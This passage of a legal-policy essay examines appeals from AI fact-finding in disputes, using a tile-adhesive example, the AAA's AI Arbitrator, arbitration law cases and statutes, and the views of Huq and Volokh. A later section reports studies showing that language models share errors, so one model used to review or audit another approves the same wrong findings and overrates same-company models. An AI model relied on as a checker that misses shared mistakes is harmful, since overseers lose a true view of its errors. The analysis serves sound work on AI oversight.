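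Even a fresh hearing may be of little use if the reviewer has only the evidence the machine had. The contractor may remember a phone call that he never mentioned because the online form had no space for it. Lawfare recommends letting people raise any legally relevant factor that the system left out. Courts usually restrict new evidence on appeal because the parties had a full chance to present it the first time. A short online form doesn't give them that chance, so an appeal from a machine's decision should allow more new evidence.

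The last choice is whether the reviewer sees the machine's answer before forming a view. Seeing it saves time and provides useful evidence if the machine is accurate, but it may also lead the reviewer to look for reasons to agree. A court could have the reviewer write down a provisional finding before seeing the machine's, then explain any change of mind. Because usually only losers appeal, a reviewer who learns that the contractor appealed can infer that the machine found against him. To hide the machine's answer, the court would have to list the parties simply as customer and contractor and not reveal which of them appealed.

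### The tile dispute with a weak and a strong appeal

Suppose the machine finds it 62% likely that the contractor used too little adhesive, and orders him to pay $4,000. He says the customer admitted on the phone that her dishwasher had leaked for weeks.

Under a weak appeal process, he has 14 days to apply, pays a $300 fee and must hand over the $4,000 immediately. To get permission to appeal, he has to identify a clear error in a finding that states a conclusion and mentions some photographs. If he does, a reviewer spends ten minutes on the file, which has the machine's finding at the top. The reviewer ignores the phone call because it is new evidence. The photographs could support either side, so the finding stands. A human has heard the appeal and followed every rule, but nobody has asked the customer about her dishwasher. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* calls this kind of review theatrical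 and warns that it teaches people to see the process as a performance.

Under a strong right of appeal, the contractor pays the $4,000 into court and gets a fresh hearing by video without needing permission. The reviewer sees the photographs and messages but not the machine's answer. When asked about the call, the customer says she mentioned a damp patch, not a leak. The reviewer has someone lift two undamaged tiles from the far side of the room, where no water could have reached, and there is adhesive under only half of each. The contractor loses again, this time because of evidence the machine never had. If the adhesive had fully covered the tiles, he would probably have won.

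The strong appeal might take a judge two hours, cost $200 for the inspection, and make the customer wait two months longer for her money. That is reasonable in a dispute over $4,000 but unreasonable for a $40 kettle, where a person could review the file from scratch in 15 minutes without charging a fee. A small dispute can justify a shorter review, but it doesn't justify deference to the machine's decision, because the reviewer can still decide the case independently in a short review.

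### What the machine has to do

An appeal also depends on what the machine reports beforehand, which should include how uncertain it is. A contractor who learns that the machine ruled against him with 62% confidence can better judge whether to appeal than one who learns only that he lost. The figure is useful only if it is calibrated, and each disputed fact should have its own, since the machine may be fairly confident about the adhesive and very uncertain about the dishwasher. The machine should also indicate why it is uncertain, because a score near 50% can mean either strong evidence on both sides or hardly any evidence.

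The machine could then refer hard cases to a judge without waiting for an appeal. Suppose it decides 1,000 cases, with a 95% chance of being right in each of 700 and a 60% chance in each of the other 300. It will get about 35 of the easier cases and 120 of the harder ones wrong. If judges take the 300 harder cases and get three-quarters of them right, the total number of errors falls from 155 to 110. If judges are also right only 60% of the time, referral doesn't reduce the total. Referral helps most when a judge can find out something the machine couldn't, by questioning a witness or having a tile lifted. It also helps people who would have wrongly lost and never appealed. But it can't replace appeals, because the machine is confident in the 35 easier cases it gets wrong and so wouldn't refer them.

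The court must also tell the loser that a machine made the finding, and how to challenge it. Ferrari Zumbini lists knowing this among the conditions for an effective appeal, along with access to the necessary information, judges who can deal with technical evidence, suitable procedures and adequate remedies. In France, a court will treat an official decision as void if it was based on an algorithm and doesn't say so.

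Finally, the system has to keep a full record of everything the parties uploaded, any instructions the court gave the model, the model version, its output and any changes staff made. Without this, a reviewer can't tell whether the machine ignored the contractor's photographs or never received them. Running the case again is a poor substitute, because the same model may give a different answer and the supplier may have withdrawn that version. The AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs for at least six months. A slow appeal can take longer, so a court should keep the logs until the last appeal is over.

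## The view that the parties' agreement is enough

On this view, the customer and the contractor may let a machine settle the tile dispute with no appeal to a human, as long as both agree. Supporters argue that people can already resolve their own disputes without a judge. The customer could drop her claim or settle for $2,000. The two of them could ask a neighbour who used to lay floors to decide, or toss a coin. They could also go to arbitration, and a court would hardly ever reconsider the award. Since the state allows all of this, supporters argue, it needs a reason to stop them choosing software, which, unlike a coin toss, processes the photographs.

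Giving up an appeal can also be a sensible bargain. An appeal takes time and money from both sides, and neither knows before a dispute arises which of them will win. A builder and a supplier might have fifty disputes over ten years. If the machine's mistakes favour each firm about equally often, they largely cancel out, whereas both firms would have to pay legal bills for every appeal.

The comparison with settling has a weakness, though. Someone who accepts a $2,000 settlement knows what they are getting, but someone who agrees to a machine's decision accepts an unknown result, and may do so years before any dispute arises. This is why Vos accepts machine decisions only where consent is free and fully informed, and why Pasquale worries about people who give up their hearings because they need money. The argument also applies only to disputes that the parties are free to settle. Parents,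 for example, can't bind a family court by agreeing that a child is safe.

### How the AI Arbitrator works

The American Arbitration Association launched the AI Arbitrator in November 2025. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) described it as the first AI tool that a major arbitration body had used to generate awards.

If the tiling contractor also worked on a block of flats and the main builder withheld $20,000 from him for bad work, both firms would have to opt in before the AI Arbitrator could decide the dispute. If either refused, the case would go through the American Arbitration Association's ordinary process. At launch the tool took only construction disputes with two parties and no live witnesses, according to the association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). That restriction excludes cases in which the arbitrator would have to decide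 which of two live witnesses to believe.

The two firms upload their arguments and evidence. According to the American Arbitration Association's *How the AAA's AI Arbitrator is Transforming Dispute Resolution*, the software picks out the claims, evidence and legal points, and shows the parties its summaries with the question "Did I get it right?" If a summary omits a message in which the builder admitted that the floor was still wet, the contractor can object, and the human arbitrator will see the objection. An appeal might correct the same omission, but months later, so this check is an advantage over a system that shows people only the result.

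According to the law firm Dechert, a specially trained human arbitrator then reads the summary and the parties' comments, and directs the software to produce a legal analysis and a draft award. The arbitrator revises the draft, issues the award and is responsible for it. The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* mentions the human only after the software has analysed the evidence, applied the law and drafted an award with citations to the file. When the arbitrator gets involved affects how easily they can disagree with the draft.

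The association trained the software on its own past construction awards and refined it with expert-labelled examples. According to a press report quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574 (Umberg)* (2026), an analysis of a bill on AI, the association used more than 1,500 past decisions and aimed to predict how a human would have ruled. Predicting a human ruling is not quite the same as finding out what happened. If arbitrators have tended to believe main builders too readily, a system that predicts their rulings well will reproduce that error.

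The parties check only whether the software has summarised their submissions accurately, so they won't catch that kind of mistake. The software could get the contractor's account right and then reject it for a bad reason, and the contractor would have to rely on the human arbitrator to notice.

The best-known example of consent to an AI decision-maker is therefore less automated than its name suggests, because its makers don't offer a decision by AI alone. The AI drafts the decision and a human signs it, much as in Nevada's unemployment appeals, except that both sides have chosen the arrangement. The association's chief executive, Bridget McCormack, has said that "Courts will always and should always have humans in the loop."

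### Claimed savings and actual use

The American Arbitration Association advertises cost savings of 35–45% and resolution 20–25% faster on its product page, *AI Arbitrator*. It has also projected that a low-value case would take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, according to Akin Gump's *International Arbitration*. The two claims about speed are hard to reconcile, because cutting a case from 60 days to 45 saves 25% of the time, but cutting it from 75 to 45 saves 40%, and from 60 to 30 saves 50%.

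The first figures must have been forecasts, because Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the tool had not issued any awards by March 2026. The law firm attributed this partly to the need for both sides' consent. McCormack had earlier described a flood of requests to use the tool. Both accounts could be true, since one side's interest doesn't produce a case unless the other side agrees. In the dispute over the flats, the builder already has the $20,000 and gains from every month of delay, so it has little reason to agree to a faster process once the argument has started.

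The association has tried to overcome reluctance with a Resolution Simulator, which generates a non-binding result from one party's submission. This gives a firm some idea of what it would be agreeing to. But a simulation based only on one side's papers will probably favor that side, so a firm that opts in because of it may be disappointed.

In early 2026, the tool still handled only construction cases, with more types expected later that year, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AAA® Wins Legalweek Leaders in Tech Law Award for the AI Arbitrator* (2026). The association's product page now also offers it for other commercial cases, but still only for two-party disputes decided on documents alone. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reported that the association expects to expand eventually into consumer and employment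 disputes.

If agreement is hard to get after a dispute has begun, businesses will seek it in the contract instead. Troutman's *The AI Arbitrator* predicts that lawyers will draft arbitration clauses differently, and Quinn Emanuel wonders whether some parties will insist on a human arbitrator. For two construction firms with lawyers, a clause like this is an ordinary business choice.

### What a court can do about a bad award

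Anyone who agrees to arbitration in the United States gives up most of their right to appeal to a court. Congress passed the Federal Arbitration Act in 1925 because judges had been hostile to arbitration. The Act makes a written agreement to arbitrate binding in any contract involving commerce, except on grounds that could undo any contract, such as fraud.

The Act protects the award just as strongly. A court can overturn an award only if the arbitrator exceeded their powers, engaged in misconduct or showed bias, the law professor David Horton told Bloomberg Government, and it generally can't examine the arbitrator's reasoning. The parties can't agree to a broader court review under the Act, because the US Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that they may not add to the Act's grounds for overturning an award. They could agree to an appeal to a second arbitrator, but they would have to pay for it.

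Even the deferential review in *Anderson v. Bessemer City* gives a losing party more protection than this. If an award states that the photographs show adhesive under every tile, when they plainly show it under half, a court would normally have to let that finding stand. Businesses have long accepted this risk with human arbitrators in exchange for a quick and final answer. When an AI drafts the award, the same rule also leaves in place any mistake in the draft that the human arbitrator failed to notice. Horton doubts that even an invented legal citation would by itself be enough to overturn an award.

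An award that no human has signed might not be enforceable under the Act. Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, notes that the Act enforces agreements according to their terms, which would seem to include a term choosing a machine. But she thinks enforcement is questionable without a human signing off on the award, and Evans concluded more firmly against it. American law therefore probably does not treat the parties' agreement as enough. A firm that wins before a machine might still sue the loser under ordinary contract law for breaking a promise to accept the result.

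In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, the first American case to raise these questions, a man who had been in arbitration with the video game company Valve argued that the arbitrator had exceeded his authority by combining claims without consent and using ChatGPT to decide the dispute. A federal court in California dismissed the case in December 2025 without deciding whether the arbitrator had done these things or whether they would matter. The court had no jurisdiction because the Arbitration Act doesn't by itself entitle anyone to go to federal court, and LaPaglia's case involved neither a question of federal law nor a dispute worth more than $75,000 with someone from another state.

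That obstacle will affect most consumers who suspect an arbitrator of relying on AI, because few consumer disputes are worth $75,000. They can try a state court instead, but the grounds for overturning an award are also narrow there. Other consumers may never suspect that AI was used, since arbitration is confidential and nobody knows how many arbitrators use these tools.

### ARIHQ v. Santé Québec

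A Canadian court went further in April 2026 and set aside an award because the arbitrator had relied on authorities that an AI made up. According to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, this appears to be the first time any court has set aside an AI-drafted award.

The dispute was over back payments that Centre de Santé Osman believed it was owed for housing adults on behalf of Santé Québec, the province's public health authority. Its contract allowed 90 days to give written notice of a disagreement. Osman asked for the money in 2021 and Santé Québec refused, but nearly three years passed before ARIHQ, the association that represents Osman, gave formal notice of a claim for about C$1.2 million. The arbitrator ruled that the 90-day limit was valid and dismissed the claim.

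ARIHQ and Osman asked the Québec Superior Court to annul the award, objecting to the short deadline and arguing that AI had evidently drafted the award. The second argument had to be about procedure, since a Québec court can't annul an award merely because the arbitrator got the law wrong. If he had misread a real precedent on deadlines, the court could not have annulled the award for that. It could intervene only if he had departed from the required procedure seriously enough to undermine the integrity of the arbitration. A minor irregularity that harmed nobody would not be enough.

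The judge found that the arbitrator had relied on cases and scholarly works that didn't exist, and that they were central to his reasoning. The arbitrator hadn't checked them and, in the court's view, hadn't decided the case himself. People who choose arbitration are entitled to a reasoned decision from the person they chose, so he could not hand over the core of that job to anyone or anything else. The court annulled the award and gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator, so ARIHQ and Osman won another hearing but not the money.

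The court did not forbid arbitrators to use AI. It recognised that AI could be useful and that an award need not be set aside just because it contains wrong citations or was produced with AI's help. Wolters Kluwer reads the decision to mean that the award would have been upheld if the arbitrator had verified his sources, or if the invented ones had been incidental. But the court held decision-makers to a stricter standard than the lawyers who appear before them, because a decision's legitimacy comes from the decision-maker's own reasons.

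Part of this reasoning supports the view that agreement is enough. If parties are entitled to the arbitrator they chose, two firms that knowingly chose a machine would seem entitled to it. But the court also worried that AI may be unable to exercise discretion, may have hidden biases and may damage public confidence in justice. Public confidence involves people outside the dispute, so the parties' agreement can't resolve that worry. The court didn't have to choose between these arguments, because nobody had agreed to AI.

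The ruling will also be hard to apply to mistakes of fact. Anyone can find out that a precedent doesn't exist by searching for it. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how a party could detect too much reliance on AI without such an obvious sign. An arbitrator who checked every citation but copied everything else from the machine would probably go undetected. If the machine had misread the date on a letter and concluded that a notice was late, the award would look like any other award with a factual error, and a court would usually leave it in place.

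### California's ban on delegation

Under California's Senate Bill 574, an arbitrator "shall not delegate any part of their decisionmaking process" to any generative AI tool (enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy, *SB 574*, 2026). Arbitrators also may not rely on AI-generated information from outside the case file unless they tell the parties beforehand and, as far as practical, let them comment. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 30 September 2026, after final votes of 75–0 in the Assembly and 39–0 in the Senate. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Carolino, *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use*, 2026).

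The rule has no exception for parties who agree. Even if two construction firms with good lawyers both want an AI to make part of the decision, they can't authorise a California arbitrator to allow it. On this point, the legislature has rejected the view that agreement is enough.

The law's effect on the AI Arbitrator is less clear. Reed Smith's *California Senate Bill 574 proposes AI regulations for attorneys, arbitrators* (2026) concluded that arbitrations based in California would be unable to use it, and the Daily Journal's *AI in ADR* expected it to become "virtually unusable" there, but both were discussing an earlier, longer version of the bill. That version also prohibited arbitrators from giving AI any task that could influence a decision, which would have covered even summarizing the evidence. The American Arbitration Association opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it, and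 the final text does not include the broader prohibition.

The association can now argue that its human arbitrators delegate nothing, because they revise the draft and make the decision. That argument is reasonable if the arbitrator reads the file and forms a view before asking for a draft, but much weaker if the arbitrator starts from the draft. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 574 (Umberg)* (2026) quotes the association as saying that the tool would "evaluate the merits of claims" and prepare draft awards, and evaluating the merits sounds very much like part of making a decision. The cut may also have changed less than it seems, because the Assembly committee had already described the longer list of prohibitions as mostly synonyms for "delegate". The tool is therefore at serious legal risk in California unless the association changes how the human and the software divide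 the work.

The new section on arbitrators sets no penalty for breaking the rule. Courts will probably clarify what it means only when a losing party asks one to overturn an award because the arbitrator let AI decide. Because the rule applies to arbitrators, it may not cover two firms that do without one and agree to pay whatever a program calculates. If so, California would restrict the use of AI more tightly when a human supervises it than when nobody does.

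### Whether federal law overrides the ban

The Federal Arbitration Act may override the law. Courts have held that the Act overrides state rules that interfere with enforcing arbitration agreements or treat them worse than other contracts.

An opponent of SB 574 could argue that it conflicts with the Act. If two firms agree that an AI tool will help to decide their disputes, the Act requires courts to enforce that agreement according to its terms, but California forbids the arbitrator to carry it out. Horton thinks a categorical ban on AI in arbitration would risk being struck down for this sort of reason, unless the US Supreme Court decided that the Act itself prohibits automated arbitration. Current precedent bars state policies that interfere with the "fundamental attributes of arbitration".

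The California Senate Judiciary Committee thought the bill was safe because it leaves people free to arbitrate and only gives guidelines for using AI when they do. That reasoning is convincing for the disclosure rule but less so for the ban on delegation, because the choice of who decides is one of the main things people get from arbitration. The state's better argument is that the ban protects this choice. Parties who appoint a particular arbitrator want that person's judgment, so requiring the arbitrator to actually decide usually gives them what they agreed to. The ban works against the agreement only when the parties wanted the AI to decide.

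A court could therefore uphold the law for ordinary arbitrations and refuse to apply it where both sides had opted in to AI. That outcome would suit the association well, and what counts as opting in would then be important.

### Contracts that nobody negotiates

Most consumers agree to arbitration by accepting a contract they had no part in writing. Sandy's *California's S.B. 82 Narrows Reach of Consumer Arbitration Agreements* reports that some studies have found arbitration clauses in more than 90% of certain consumer contracts. Someone opening an account can't remove the clause, and a rival company's contract will probably have the same one. A company that wanted an AI to decide its customers' complaints would need to add only a sentence or two to its contract.

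Disney invoked such a clause when a man sued over his wife's death, in a case connected with a restaurant at Disney World. It asked the court to send the case to arbitration because of terms he had accepted years earlier when he signed up for its streaming service, Disney+. It dropped the request after a public outcry (McGuireWoods, 2025). He had accepted the terms, but it would be absurd to conclude that he had chosen an arbitrator to decide who was to blame for his wife's death.

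California responded with another law, SB 82, in force since January 2026. It limits a consumer arbitration clause to disputes about the product or service in the contract. For example, if a gym's van hits a member in a supermarket car park, the gym may no longer be able to use the membership agreement to require arbitration, as Reed Smith's *California SB 82 and the end of infinite arbitration* explains. This law may also conflict with the Federal Arbitration Act. SB 82 doesn't help a member who thinks the gym has overcharged them. Such disputes are small and are decided on documents, so they are the ones a company would most like to give to an AI.

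The bargain that makes sense for two firms also works out differently here. The builder and the supplier could expect the machine's mistakes to even out over fifty disputes. A gym member is always the customer and may have one dispute in ten years, while the company has thousands of disputes with customers and chooses the system. Suppose it has 10,000 disputes a year worth $100 each, and can choose between a system that finds for customers half the time and one that does so 45% of the time. The second saves it $50,000 a year without anyone tampering with the system, and no individual customer sees enough cases to notice. Without an appeal, there may be no second decision to show which system was right.

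Ordinary contract law gives customers some protection, because the Arbitration Act lets courts refuse to enforce a clause on grounds that would defeat any contract. A judge might reject a clause that was grossly unfair or that hid the use of AI in small print. But a customer with a $100 dispute would have to go to court to find out, and a clearly worded clause might well survive. European law gives more protection, since a customer who consents to an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR can still ask for a human to intervene.

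Workers have more at stake, since a finding that someone stole from the till can cost them their job and make the next one harder to get. Lawyers who represent employees already think arbitration favours employers, and AI adds to their concern. Schmitz expects even more resistance in labour arbitration, which deals with disputes under union contracts. Consent is stronger there than in most workplaces, because a union has negotiated the terms. The expected resistance suggests that people also care about what they could lose and who decides, even when a union has bargained for them.

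### Agreeing after the dispute has started

Consent would mean more if it counted only when given after the dispute had arisen. By then the customer with the cracked tiles knows that $4,000 is at stake, what evidence she has and whether the case depends on her word against the contractor's. She can ask how often the machine is wrong and compare using the machine with having a hearing. If she still prefers an answer this week, it is hard to argue that the law should protect her from her own choice.

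The AI Arbitrator's slow start shows a drawback of this rule. If both sides have to agree after a dispute has begun, the side that benefits from delay can refuse, leaving the other with a process that may cost more than the claim is worth. A company could argue, with some justification, that a ban on advance agreement would deprive its customers of a quick and cheap decision.

The law could instead let the party who writes the contract commit itself in advance and leave the other party free to choose once there is a dispute. The contractor's standard terms might promise that he will accept a machine's decision if the customer asks for one. When the tiles crack, she can take up the offer or go to court. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service already works somewhat like this, although people make its final decisions. Those decisions bind the firm only if the customer accepts them. The contractor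 can't complain that he didn't understand terms he wrote himself, and he can't prevent a machine decision by delaying. The customer still has a poor choice if her only alternative is a $3,000 hearing, but she has one more option than before.

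## The view that an accurate machine is owed, not a human

On the fourth view, only accuracy matters. If a machine decides more tile disputes correctly than judges do, the loser has no claim to a human judge, even if nobody asked for their consent to the machine. Allowing appeals to a human could increase the number of wrong findings.

### Four grounds for a human decision

The American law professor Aziz Huq, in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), considered four grounds for a general right to a human decision and rejected them all. He was writing about decisions that governments make in large numbers and with plenty of past data, such as who gets welfare or bail. People always shape these systems by choosing the data and the goal, so he reasoned that a right to a human decision must mean a right to have a human step in after the machine has classified someone, which makes his article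 largely about appeals.

He expects a machine to make fewer mistakes than a human when both can do the same task, though his examples are mostly predictions about defendants. American law doesn't promise a correct result in every case, as *Mathews v. Eldridge* showed, and even proof beyond reasonable doubt allows some wrongful convictions.

A second possible ground is that people should be able to take part in decisions about them and give their reasons. Huq doubts that a human hearing always respects people more. A powerful stranger may go through a claimant's failings in public, and may simply dislike her. She may hope for mercy, but nobody has a right to it. But he admits in a footnote that he may have no complete answer to people who think a state is legitimate only if those it judges can take part.

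Huq takes more seriously the argument that people can correct mistakes. Catherine Taylor, from Arkansas, was refused housing assistance because of a mistake in an automated background check, which was discovered only when a person investigated. Huq replies that undeserving applicants, whom he calls Elizabeth Taylors, will appeal too. Wealth and education may predict who appeals more reliably than the strength of the case does, and a reviewer can't easily tell these applicants from deserving ones. Reversing a correct decision also does harm, for example when someone in greater need misses out on a benefit as a result.

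This objection succeeds if human review creates more errors than it fixes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a machine makes 1,000 tile findings and gets 80 wrong. Of the 80 people who wrongly lost, 40 appeal, and so do 92 of the 920 who deserved to lose. A reviewer who decides 85% of these appeals correctly fixes 34 errors and creates about 14, leaving about 60. A reviewer who is right only 60% of the time fixes 24 and creates about 37, leaving about 93. The reviewer has to be right about 70% of the time to fix as many errors as they create.

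Huq also rejects a narrower appeal for people who fell just on the wrong side of the machine's threshold. Legal rules often settle in advance which facts count, so new facts may be irrelevant. If the machine lacks relevant information, he would rather improve it for everyone than correct one case at a time.

The third ground is that the state should give reasons and treat people as individuals. Huq answers that judges often rule on objections without explanation, that a machine's designers have already built reasons into it, and that human judgment also relies on generalisations. But he concedes a point about findings of past fact, using the example of a laptop that shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue because it usually is. A friend walking past sees that it is blue. Both are probably right, but only the friend would have noticed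 if it had been red.

The difference matters when a court is deciding who is to blame. If a machine found against contractors because most contractors in such disputes had used too little adhesive, a contractor would gain nothing by using more. Huq accepts that statistical evidence lacks this deterrent effect, but notes that deterrence is the state's interest, not the individual's, and that machines can also use individual evidence. Current AI can examine photographs of the floor in dispute. The objection still applies if the photographs are unclear and the system relies on what usually happens instead, and the contractor might not be able to tell from the result that it had done so.

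The remaining ground is the effect on other people. Cheap machine decisions may tempt the state to use its powers more, officials may trust the output too readily, and power may shift to whoever owns the data. Huq shares some of these worries but thinks an individual right is a poor remedy, because it depends on who happens to complain. Regular audits would check officials' trust in the machine more directly, and breaking up concentrations of power would be a more direct remedy for the shift in power.

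### A right to a well-calibrated machine

Huq tentatively proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human one. The machine would have to avoid relying on flawed training data, meet the industry's usual standards, and respect due process, privacy and equality. He leaves most of the detail for later work. Canada's Supreme Court required something similar in *Ewert* when it made the prison service show that its risk tools worked for Indigenous prisoners.

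Statistical calibration, where a system's stated probabilities match the outcomes, is a narrower test. A system can pass it and still be useless. If contractors did bad work in 700 of 1,000 tile disputes, a program that never reads the case files and always reports a 70% chance of bad work is perfectly calibrated. It would find for the customer every time, and all 300 contractors who did good work would lose.

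A better program might report a 90% chance of bad work in 750 of the disputes and a 10% chance in the other 250. If contractors did bad work in 675 of the first group and 25 of the second, this program is also perfectly calibrated, but it makes only 100 wrong findings, 75 against contractors and 25 against customers.

The 75 contractors who wrongly lost may have something in common. Suppose 100 of the 750 disputes were about slate, and only 50 of those contractors did bad work. The program put the chance of bad work at 90% in the slate disputes when the true figure was 50%, so 50 of the 75 had laid slate. The program would still look accurate across all 750 disputes, and only a separate test on slate would reveal the problem.

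Splitting the cases further can't completely solve this. The other 25 contractors laid ordinary tiles properly, and the program was right about ordinary tiles 96% of the time. A system can be well calibrated for every group that anyone thinks to test and still be wrong about an individual. On Huq's account, the main question for these 25 is whether a flawed system judged them, and a mistake in an individual case doesn't by itself show that the law has wronged them.

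### What the argument leaves out

Even if people are owed only accuracy, the contractor who remembers the customer admitting to a leak is a problem for this view. Better training data won't help him, because no dataset contains that phone call. His evidence concerns the cause of the damage, which is already legally relevant, so he isn't asking the court to consider an unexpected factor. If he is owed accuracy, he is owed a way to submit that evidence, though perhaps a machine could consider it.

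Huq's evidence that human review makes decisions worse also comes largely from officials who overrode predictions of reoffending. Those officials could not check whether a prediction was correct at the time, but someone reviewing a finding about tiles can have a tile lifted to check it.

He also never argued that machines should take over trials. He excluded decisions with a moral element, which he thought included many of the legal and even factual questions that courts settle. Whether a contractor worked competently may be one such question. He based these limits on what machine learning could do in 2020, and thought at least one of them, the difficulty of working out causes, might disappear within a decade. His reasoning may therefore cover more cases now, but a court would need new evidence of accuracy for each new kind of case.

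### Judging the machine by its opinions

Volokh (2019), an American law professor, goes further in *Chief Justice Robots*. He would accept AI judges, and even AI jurors, if they passed the right test. He argues that we should assess a judge's output and not the process behind it. His test is named after John Henry, who raced a steam drill in an American folk song. A program and perhaps ten ordinary judges decide the same cases, and experts compare their opinions without knowing who wrote them. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average judge.

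On questions of law, Volokh would judge the program by how often its opinions persuade experts that the result is right, because lawyers often disagree about the correct answer. The program could write the best opinion it can for each possible result and choose the most convincing. If its drafts kept persuading judges, a court could let it decide cases alone, much as a law firm makes an associate a partner and stops checking every brief. He accepts that this would generally require constitutional amendments in the United States.

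Volokh would test findings of fact for accuracy instead of using the persuasion test. He would give the program and the judges recorded testimony and documents from cases where the organisers know the truth, perhaps because decisive evidence turned up later. In the tile dispute, the organisers could lift the tiles, keep the result to themselves, and see whether the program and the judges reached the right answer from the photographs and messages alone.

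Facts need their own test because a false account can be convincing. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 language models without internet access and found that those whose written answers stuck most closely to the question tended to be less correct. Volokh trusts retired judges to see through empty rhetoric, and they probably would on a point of law. But if an opinion leaves out the text message about the dishwasher, a panel that reads only the opinion can't know it is missing.

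Some critics reject the idea that output is all that matters. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that even a system that accurately predicted a good judge's decisions would be undesirable, because its predictions would come from correlations in things like the syntax of legal texts. Volokh had already answered a related objection, that a machine can't truly follow rules because it has no commitment to them. He thinks it is enough that its opinions are consistent with the rules. His answer is more convincing for facts than for law, because a factual question, such as whether there is enough adhesive under the tiles, has a right answer. Still, a correlation that works on the test cases may fail on an unfamiliar floor, so the process matters to anyone whose case is unusual.

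Volokh is more worried about hacking and hidden faults. One program might decide a large share of a country's cases, which would make it far more rewarding to corrupt than a single judge. If anyone could run a copy, a rich litigant could try thousands of versions of a statement to find the wording that wins. A test on ordinary cases might never reveal such a weakness, because nobody in the test is trying to exploit it.

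### Appeal to a second machine

If the law owes people accuracy, an appeal could go to another machine. The appeal would be quick and cheap, and the contractor could add the phone call to his file. Volokh doubts the point of having "much the same AI program" review a decision, but he suggests replacing juries with several programs, each from a different company, that would have to agree unanimously or by a large majority.

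The value of a second machine depends on whether it makes the same mistakes. Suppose each machine errs with probability *p*, and *r* is the correlation between their errors, where 0 means that a mistake by one reveals nothing about the other and 1 means that they always err together. The chance that both are wrong is:

*p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*)

The first term is the chance that two independent machines would both be wrong, and the second is the extra risk from shared errors. If each machine gets 8% of cases wrong, the results are:

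| Correlation (*r*) | Both machines wrong | Chance that the second repeats a mistake by the first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64% | 8% |
| 0.25 | 2.5% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 4.3% | 54% |
| 1 | 8% | 100% |

If the two machines' errors were independent, a contractor who wrongly lost would have a 92% chance of winning his appeal. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, his chance would fall to 46%. More accurate machines would wrong fewer people, but they wouldn't much improve those people's chances on appeal. If each machine erred only 1% of the time and the correlation was still 0.5, the second would repeat about half of the first one's mistakes.

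### Why language models share mistakes

Recent studies have measured correlations around this level. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI judge which of two AI-written answers was better. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent models would have.

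Choosing between two answers is a different task from reading a case file, but models have made the same errors on legal questions too. When Manrique and colleagues gave 15 models multiple-choice legal questions, the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a court that didn't already know the answer couldn't tell which model to believe.

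Unanimity among models is also weaker evidence than it looks. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were logically related. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were worth about two independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent models with the same error rates should almost always have been right when they agreed.

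Models that learn from much of the same text and then go through similar training can easily pick up the same faults. If two models saw few slate floors in training, both may misread a photograph of one. *SynthAVE* (2026), which had a panel of models check product labels, reports an error correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families.

Buying the second machine from another company would therefore help somewhat, but perhaps not as much as a court would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Question difficulty doesn't seem to fully explain this. Kohli found that it accounted for only a small part of the effect, and Hossain and colleagues found that adjusting for it made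 little difference, though their experiment could not identify the cause.

A court could choose a very different model as the reviewer, but that model would probably be less accurate. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the leading models and smaller, openly available ones, which were right about 66% of the time. If one of these smaller models reviewed a machine that erred in 8% of cases, both would be wrong in about 3.6% of cases, only slightly better than the 4.3% in the table. The weaker model would also wrongly disagree with the first machine in about 30% of cases.

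Shared errors also affect the audits that Huq prefers to individual appeals. A court might use one model to check another's findings, but the checker will approve a wrong finding whenever it makes the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that models used as checkers overrated less accurate models, especially ones from the same company. An audit therefore needs some cases where people have established the truth independently.

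### Using the second machine to find hard cases

Replacing the first machine's answer with the second's might not reduce errors. Suppose there are 10,000 findings, each machine errs 8% of the time, the correlation between their errors is 0.5 and every loser appeals. The second machine corrects 368 mistakes and makes 368 new ones, so there are still 800 wrong findings. Appeals to it reduce the total only if people who wrongly lost are sufficiently more likely to appeal than people who deserved to lose, or if they add evidence that the first machine didn't have.

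The court could instead run both machines on every case and send their disagreements to a judge. The judge would get 736 cases, and the first machine would be wrong in half of them, so this would be a good use of the judge's time. But the machines would agree on the wrong answer in another 432 cases, and no human would look at those without a separate right to appeal.

A judge could make more mistakes than the second machine and still catch more of the first one's. Suppose judges get 12% of tile disputes wrong, but their errors have a correlation of 0.1 with the first machine's. A judge would then correct about 77% of the first machine's mistakes, compared with 46% for the second machine. But in about 10% of all cases, the judge would be wrong where the first machine had been right, compared with under 4% for the second machine. The judge is therefore the better choice only if enough of the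 people who appeal have wrongly lost. The correlation would probably rise if the judge read the first machine's finding before looking at the photographs.

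## How accurate AI fact-finding is

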